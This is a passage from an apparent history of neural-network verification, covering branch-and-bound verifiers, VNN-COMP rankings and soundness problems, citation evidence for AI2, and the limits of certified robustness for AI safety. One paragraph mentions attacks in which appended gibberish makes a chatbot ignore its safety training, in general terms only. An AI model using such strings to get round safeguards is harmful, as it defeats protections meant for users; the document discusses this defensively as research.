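Ordinary bound propagation fails to prove the cases in the last two rows, although there is no ReLU left to split, because it covers every x from −2 to 2, including values that the case excludes. The fourth case contains no inputs at all. Xu and colleagues pointed out that branch and bound with such bounds is therefore incomplete, which some earlier work had overlooked. They fixed this by calling a linear-programming solver when they needed to check whether a case contained any inputs.

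*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) built the signs into the bounds. In the third case x is at least 0, so adding βx to the output, with β ≥ 0, never lowers it. The maximum of −x + βx over the whole interval is therefore a valid upper bound for the case, and at β = 1 it is 0. In the fourth case x is at most 0, so the verifier can add −βx, and β = 1 gives −1. With a second multiplier for x − 1 ≥ 0, it could push this bound down without limit, which proves that the case is empty. A program could instead shorten the interval for x in this example, but in a network with hundreds of inputs such a condition usually cuts across the region at an angle, and multipliers still work there.

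Once the verifier has split every ReLU of uncertain sign, each case is linear and the best multipliers give its exact extreme value. There are finitely many cases, so the search ends with a proof or a counterexample, although it may take a very long time. In practice, the verifier drops a case as soon as its bound is good enough to prove the property, and it splits first on the ReLUs likely to improve the bound most.

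These bounds are also used because they are fast to compute. The work is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once, whereas linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel. Xu and colleagues reported a speed-up of about 30 times over basic branch and bound with linear programming, and Wang and colleagues reported a speed-up of up to about 1,000 times. The α,β-CROWN team has since added cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints, and splitting rules for functions other than ReLU.

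Researchers at ETH Zurich also adopted branch and bound. In 2022 Claudio Ferrari, Mark Niklas Müller, Nikola Jovanović and Martin Vechev presented MN-BaB, which adds PRIMA's constraints on groups of neurons to the bounds for each case. Each case then takes longer, but fewer cases need splitting. MN-BaB also relies on multipliers and graphics processors, so by this point ETH researchers were also borrowing ideas from the CROWN line.

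### Marabou

Marabou comes from a third line of work, that of Reluplex, and Guy Katz and Clark Barrett worked on both tools. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the Marabou team's description of it as a toolkit that turns a question about a network into a constraint satisfaction problem and solves it by complete analysis. Marabou accepts questions about any linear property and supports many kinds of layers besides ReLU.

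Marabou now supplements its solver with abstract interpretation, a specialised convex optimisation procedure and an algorithm called Split-and-Conquer, which lets it work in parallel. For the 2024 benchmark on vision transformers, it first ran what Brix and colleagues call "DeepPoly-style abstract interpretation" and then passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Marabou had thus adopted a technique derived from AI2, although the tool itself had a separate origin.

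Other programs also combine these lines of research. NeuralSAT pairs abstractions of the network with conflict-driven clause learning, in which a solver records why a combination of choices failed so that it can avoid repeating it. The verifier nnenum added linear bounds to its zonotopes, and its developers compare these bounds to "the DeepPoly method or the CROWN approach".

### The competitions

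The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. A benchmark is a set of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost, with settings that the tools' developers provide. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns none. The tool with the most points on a benchmark receives a score of 100, and the others receive proportional scores. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks. As a result, the 12 instances of one benchmark in 2026 counted as much as the 1,080 of another.

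The first competition had no overall ranking, and α,β-CROWN has won every one since. ERAN, the ETH toolkit, finished behind α,β-CROWN and the tool VeriNet in 2021. MN-BaB came second in 2022, and Marabou came second in 2023. The table gives the later placings from Brix and colleagues; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025); and Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool is not in that year's results.

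| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Marabou | 3 | – | – |

In 2026 α,β-CROWN scored 2344.0 out of 2400 in the regular track, followed by Vibecheck with 2278.6 and PyRAT with 1813.6. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines zonotopes, slope tuning in the style of α-CROWN, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on graphics processors, so it draws on every line of work in this history except Marabou's. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, is an abstract-interpretation tool built on several kinds of zonotopes and also uses branch and bound. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses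 zonotopes with splitting and came sixth with 1055.5.

The tools differ much more in proofs than in counterexamples. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and proved 1,982 properties, while PyRAT found 1,093 and proved 1,586. SuperSimple, a baseline that Konstantin Kaulen wrote for the competition, found 1,007 counterexamples but proved only 544 properties. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. The lack of splitting probably explains much of the difference, although SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

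The competition ranking measures how well particular programs, with their tuning and engineering, do on the chosen benchmarks. It shows that linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors currently work best, which Ladner and colleagues also conclude. But it is a poor measure of AI2's influence because it cannot show where a program's ideas came from. Tools that nobody enters are not ranked, so the absence of Marabou and the ETH tools in 2025 and 2026 is no evidence that their methods had stopped mattering.

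The descriptions of the tools are better evidence, but they also need careful interpretation. Marabou's use of DeepPoly-style analysis is a clear case of influence from the AI2 line. CORA's use of zonotopes is not evidence of that influence, because CORA already existed in 2015 as a tool for analysing continuous and hybrid systems. PyRAT is a less clear case, because it applies abstract interpretation with zonotopes to neural networks, as AI2 did, but its developers do not mention AI2 in their competition entry. α,β-CROWN's wins are little evidence for or against AI2's influence, since its bounds have a separate origin.

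### How sound the tools are

A verifier with a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers because of rounding, bugs or faults in other software that it calls. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs. They make no such claim for GPUs, which the fastest verifiers depend on.

Rounding also makes it harder to decide which tool is right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove the original property while another found a counterexample only to the loosened version, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample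 to penalise a tool that proved the property.

Software errors can be more serious. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou was unsound on the vision-transformer benchmark. Marabou's optimiser, Gurobi, could report that no counterexample was possible on instances where the teams expected one. The DeepPoly-style bounds may have been correct, but Marabou's final answer also depended on Gurobi.

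To catch such errors, the organisers need instances with known answers. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks, so the correct answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench, by the α,β-CROWN team, contains networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks such as PGD rarely find. If a verifier reports a proof that one of these networks has no counterexample, it is wrong, even if no other tool can find one.

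In 2026 Ladner and colleagues counted these incorrect results, a category that includes missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. The numbers are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer traces its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out, which does not make a proof wrong. SobolBox, however, is unsound by design. It samples inputs and can report that a property holds because it found no violation.

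A low count is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows the true answer on most benchmarks, and a false proof is penalized only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues therefore want verifiers eventually to accompany each positive answer with a proof that a separate, much simpler program could check.

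## Citations and the place of certified robustness in AI safety

Citations are better evidence of AI2's influence than competition rankings, but the count varies by source. PapersFlow's *Certified Robustness Verification*, an undated guide on an AI-based search site for research papers, lists 794 citations for AI2 and 585 for DeepPoly, published a year later. It lists 620 for a 2019 paper on randomized smoothing, a separate approach that adds random noise to many copies of an input and gives a guarantee, with high probability, about the most common answer. The guide leaves out Reluplex and CROWN, so it doesn't provide a comparison with the main methods from outside ETH Zurich.

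Other indexes give much lower figures. In April 2025, Rankless's profile of Timon Gehr listed 674 citations for all 12 of his indexed papers. PapersFlow's figures for AI2 and DeepPoly alone total 1,379, more than twice as many. The MaRDI portal, a German index of mathematical research, lists only 59 works that cite Gehr and colleagues, and some of these appear to be software packages.

Several hundred works cite AI2, but any exact count is less reliable because it depends on the index used. An index counts a citation only if it includes the citing work and matches the reference to the right paper. Machine-learning researchers often publish a preprint before the conference paper, so an index without preprints will find fewer citations, and one that lists the two versions separately may count some citations twice.

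### What the citing works took from AI2

Some of these works extend the method. Charon, the verifier in *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), searches for a counterexample, attempts a proof by abstract interpretation, and splits the region if both fail. Swarat Chaudhuri worked on both Charon and AI2, so this extension was not fully independent. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes the error introduced by quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits and slightly changes its outputs. The paper uses abstract transformers for the original network's layers that follow "the established framework" of Gehr and colleagues.

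Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, reuse the matrix, zonotope and four input points from AI2's worked example, but give each point a probability of 1/4 and follow the probabilities through the layer. In a simpler example, two inputs each take a whole-number value from −3 to 3 with equal probability, and two neurons both apply ReLU to the sum of the inputs. Both neurons output 0 with probability 4/7 and a positive number with probability 3/7, whereas an ordinary abstract interpreter could report only that both outcomes are possible. Zhang and Wiklicky describe their analysis as covering the average case and not the safe, worst case, so it is no substitute for AI2 when an attacker chooses the input.

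Reviews such as those by Urban and Miné and by Albarghouthi credit AI2, which shows that specialists recognise it but not that they use it. The 2025 monograph by Singh and colleagues calls abstract interpretation the most popular framework for analysing realistic networks, though the group includes developers of DeepPoly and CROWN and was therefore judging its own field. Citations can also be critical, and one work on the MaRDI list is about exploiting floating-point errors in verified networks, a weakness that AI2's soundness theorem does not cover.

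Citation counts also miss indirect influence. Researchers who use DeepZ or DeepPoly build on AI2 indirectly, whether or not they cite it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the toolbox CORA to verify parts of a language model. It cites Antoine Girard's 2005 work for zonotopes and the DeepZ paper for the rule that encloses nonlinear layers. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents Scepter, a system that runs eight analyses, including DeepZ and DeepPoly, on 44 networks, the largest with millions of neurons.

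### Robustness in the safety agendas

The full title of the AI2 paper includes the phrase "safety and robustness certification", but "safety" has a narrower meaning there than in most discussions of AI risk. In program analysis, a safety property requires that a program never do some specified bad thing, and Gehr and colleagues give robustness as an example. AI safety researchers also worry about systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. Gehr does not appear to have made any public statement about AI risk, and his view can't be inferred from a paper on program analysis.

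AI safety researchers were interested in verification before AI2 was published in 2018. In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published a list of research priorities for robust and beneficial AI. The list included verification (checking whether a system meets its specification) and validity (checking whether a system that meets its specification could still behave badly).

In September 2018, a few months after the AI2 paper, researchers at DeepMind divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means defining what a system should do, robustness means keeping it within safe limits when conditions change, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it in use. AI2 addresses a small part of robustness, and its proofs could also contribute to assurance.

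*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors, again named robustness as a main problem in 2021. But it also questioned the kind of robustness that most verifiers prove. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, list it among the works that object to studying only attackers who make small changes of bounded size. (ℓp stands for a family of ways to measure that size.)

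*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, gives verification a much larger role. They want AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees, which require three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model

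AI2 is a verifier in this sense, but the other two components are almost trivial for it. It needs no model of the world, because its proofs concern only the network's outputs, which the weights determine completely. Its specification requires only that one output be larger than the others. Most of the difficulty in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal lies in the world model and the specification.

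All these agendas share an aim with AI2, but that is weak evidence that AI2 influenced them. Interest in proving properties of AI systems had several sources, including decades of work on verifying ordinary software.

### What a robustness proof leaves out

A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for all nearby inputs, even if that answer is harmful. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) puts it, certification establishes that a prediction is stable, "not that it is *correct*". Certified accuracy corrects for this on test images by counting only the certified images that the network also labels correctly. This requires knowing the right label, which may not be known for a new input in actual use.

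The same reasoning applies to harmful goals. If a system competently pursues the wrong goal, making it robust to small input disturbances does not correct the goal and could even make the system pursue it more reliably.

Harmful behaviour is also hard to specify. A verifier for an image classifier only has to compare a few numbers, but for a language model, a requirement such as "never help anyone build a weapon" would have to become a condition on sequences of words. Whether a text helps depends on its meaning and on what the reader already knows. Mangal and colleagues argue that even general similarity between two images probably has no formal definition that a verifier could use. A developer could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might then fool both networks at once.

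They use this point to defend small, measurable changes, since a verifier can at least handle those precisely. But it also means that faster computers alone will not allow methods like AI2 to verify richer properties.

Even a correct proof about software covers only part of what happens in the world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. This could rule out certain design errors, but not a failed transistor or a bad landing. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything dangerous would require much more, because someone would first have to define which sequences are dangerous to a human body. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says such proposals ask for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The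 speaker supports using AI to write formally verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI systems.

Another FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*, takes the opposite view and describes a way to avoid verifying the network. An automated method extracts the algorithm from a network that has learned to add numbers and writes it as Python code. The researchers then translate the code into Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and prove that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example but concludes that the approach is feasible, and on that basis proposes a ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for selling drugs.

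If the extracted program can do the whole job, developers no longer need a proof about the network, and AI2's loose bounds no longer matter. But addition has an exact definition, and the addition example does not show how to write an exact definition of harmlessness. Some supporters of provable safety accept most of the practical objections and agree that engineers rarely use formal methods today. They expect this to change because AI systems will get better at mathematics and society will face much stronger adversaries.

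### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal and colleagues defend certified robustness on narrower grounds. They concede that developers deploy models known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that "certified defenses are not widely adopted". They also accept that the usual threat model is unrealistic. It is too weak because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and too strong because it gives the attacker control over every part of the input.

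They answer that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement, since a network that fails when an attacker makes an invisible change is unlikely to withstand an attacker who can do more. Some methods also carry over to other kinds of change, such as the image rotations that DeepPoly handled. Mangal and colleagues describe attacks on language models in which a string of gibberish added to a request makes a chatbot ignore its safety training. It is less clear how to extend the methods to these attacks, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that such strings do not fit directly into the usual regions.

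They favour proofs over tests mainly because tests go out of date. A defence that stops every known attack may fail against the next one, whereas a proof covers all attacks within the stated region, including those not yet invented. Mangal and colleagues express this in terms of accuracy. If a network has a certified accuracy of 60% at radius ε over the whole distribution of inputs, no attacker limited to changes of size ε can push its accuracy below 60%, provided that the true labels don't change within that radius. A test set gives only an estimate of the certified accuracy, but standard statistics can bound the error. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution, apart from the attacker's changes.

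A system can also run the verifier on each input during use and refuse to answer when the proof fails. Any answer it gives is then the same one it would have given before the attack. But an attacker can cause refusals on purpose, which Mangal and colleagues note can make the system less useful.

Such a check has to be very fast, and they argue that proofs about a finished, ordinary network, the kind of verification AI2 became known for, are too slow or too loose. They argue that certification is mainly useful when developers train the network for it. In the 2021 competition, the best tools could need five minutes per instance to settle up to 80% of the instances on a small residual network. DiffAI is closer to what they recommend, so the criticism applies more to AI2 as a tool than to the research that followed it.

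They favour a Lipschitz bound instead. Suppose the lead of one label's score over another can never change by more than K times the distance the input moves. If the network's chosen label leads every other by at least Δ, no input change smaller than Δ/K can alter the answer. With K = 2 and a lead of 3, for example, the answer cannot change if the input moves less than 1.5. A developer computes K once, after training, and each later check takes a single division.

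This method's weakness is that K is usually the product of a bound for each layer, so the errors multiply too. If the bound for each of ten layers is 1.5 times too large, K is almost 58 times too large and the guaranteed radius almost 58 times too small. Developers therefore have to design and train networks to keep these bounds tight. Mangal and colleagues cite a proof that for any data whose classes are far enough apart, some function is accurate, robust and exactly certifiable in this way. The proof does not show how to train a network to compute that function, and several members of the group develop Lipschitz methods themselves. Later work supports some of their optimism, however. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites LipNeXt, which scaled Lipschitz certification to models with billions of parameters. The largest certified models are therefore certified with a method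 other than AI2's.

### From image classifiers to language models

The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues used in the 2026 competition give an idea of what general-purpose verifiers can attempt. One contains VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and another contains vision transformers. AI2's largest network had 53,000 neurons. But size is only part of the difficulty, because a large network can be easy to verify if the input region is small enough.

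The competition's language benchmark, safenlp, is much more modest. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with 128 hidden units then assigns the sentence to one of two classes. The tools verify only the classifier, not how the language model produces the numbers, so an attacker's rewording of a sentence may produce numbers outside the verified region. Researchers first developed this kind of verification for computer vision, as Casadio notes in work on language, and it is still much more advanced there.

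*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies zonotopes directly to language models to certify fairness, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies them to GPT-2 one layer at a time. Bounds for single layers do not prove a property of the whole model, because errors grow as the analysis moves through the layers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to verify the whole of GPT-2 by showing that the model's choice of the next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. The method uses a zonotope to enclose the rates at which the outputs respond to the inputs. Calculating these rates for all 50,257 tokens GPT-2 can choose from takes too much computation, so the method calculates them for a limited number of candidates. It also relies on a bound estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety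 factor.

With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of 50 texts at a radius of 0.002, but some results were unsound. With a factor of 2, it certified 40% and produced no unsound results in 450 combinations of text and radius, 150 of them on GPT-2 and 300 on a smaller model, BERT-tiny. This is good experimental evidence, but not a proof of soundness like AI2's. The radius also applies to the numbers that represent the text, not to its wording, and replacing a single word could change those numbers by far more than 0.002.

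Another approach resembles extracting a program for addition. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one behaviour at the scale of GPT-2, closing quotation marks, for a declared set of prompts. The proof covers a component the researchers built for this purpose, not the original model's mechanism, and they found a counterexample outside the declared set. Closing a quotation mark is also far easier to define than most of what people mean by safe behaviour.

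### Standards and aviation

Formal verification is most promising in engineering fields where regulators already expect such evidence and networks have a narrow task. In 2023 the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 set out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. That year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also published a joint report on formal methods for assuring machine-learning systems in aircraft.

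These documents appeared in the same year that Mangal and colleagues wrote that certified defences were not widely adopted, but they do not contradict that claim. A standard sets out how developers should carry out and document an assessment, and a joint report discusses what a regulator might accept. Neither shows that an airline or a manufacturer relies on such a proof in service. Both also cover formal methods in general, including the descendants of Reluplex and CROWN as well as those of AI2, so they are better evidence of the field's influence than of AI2's.
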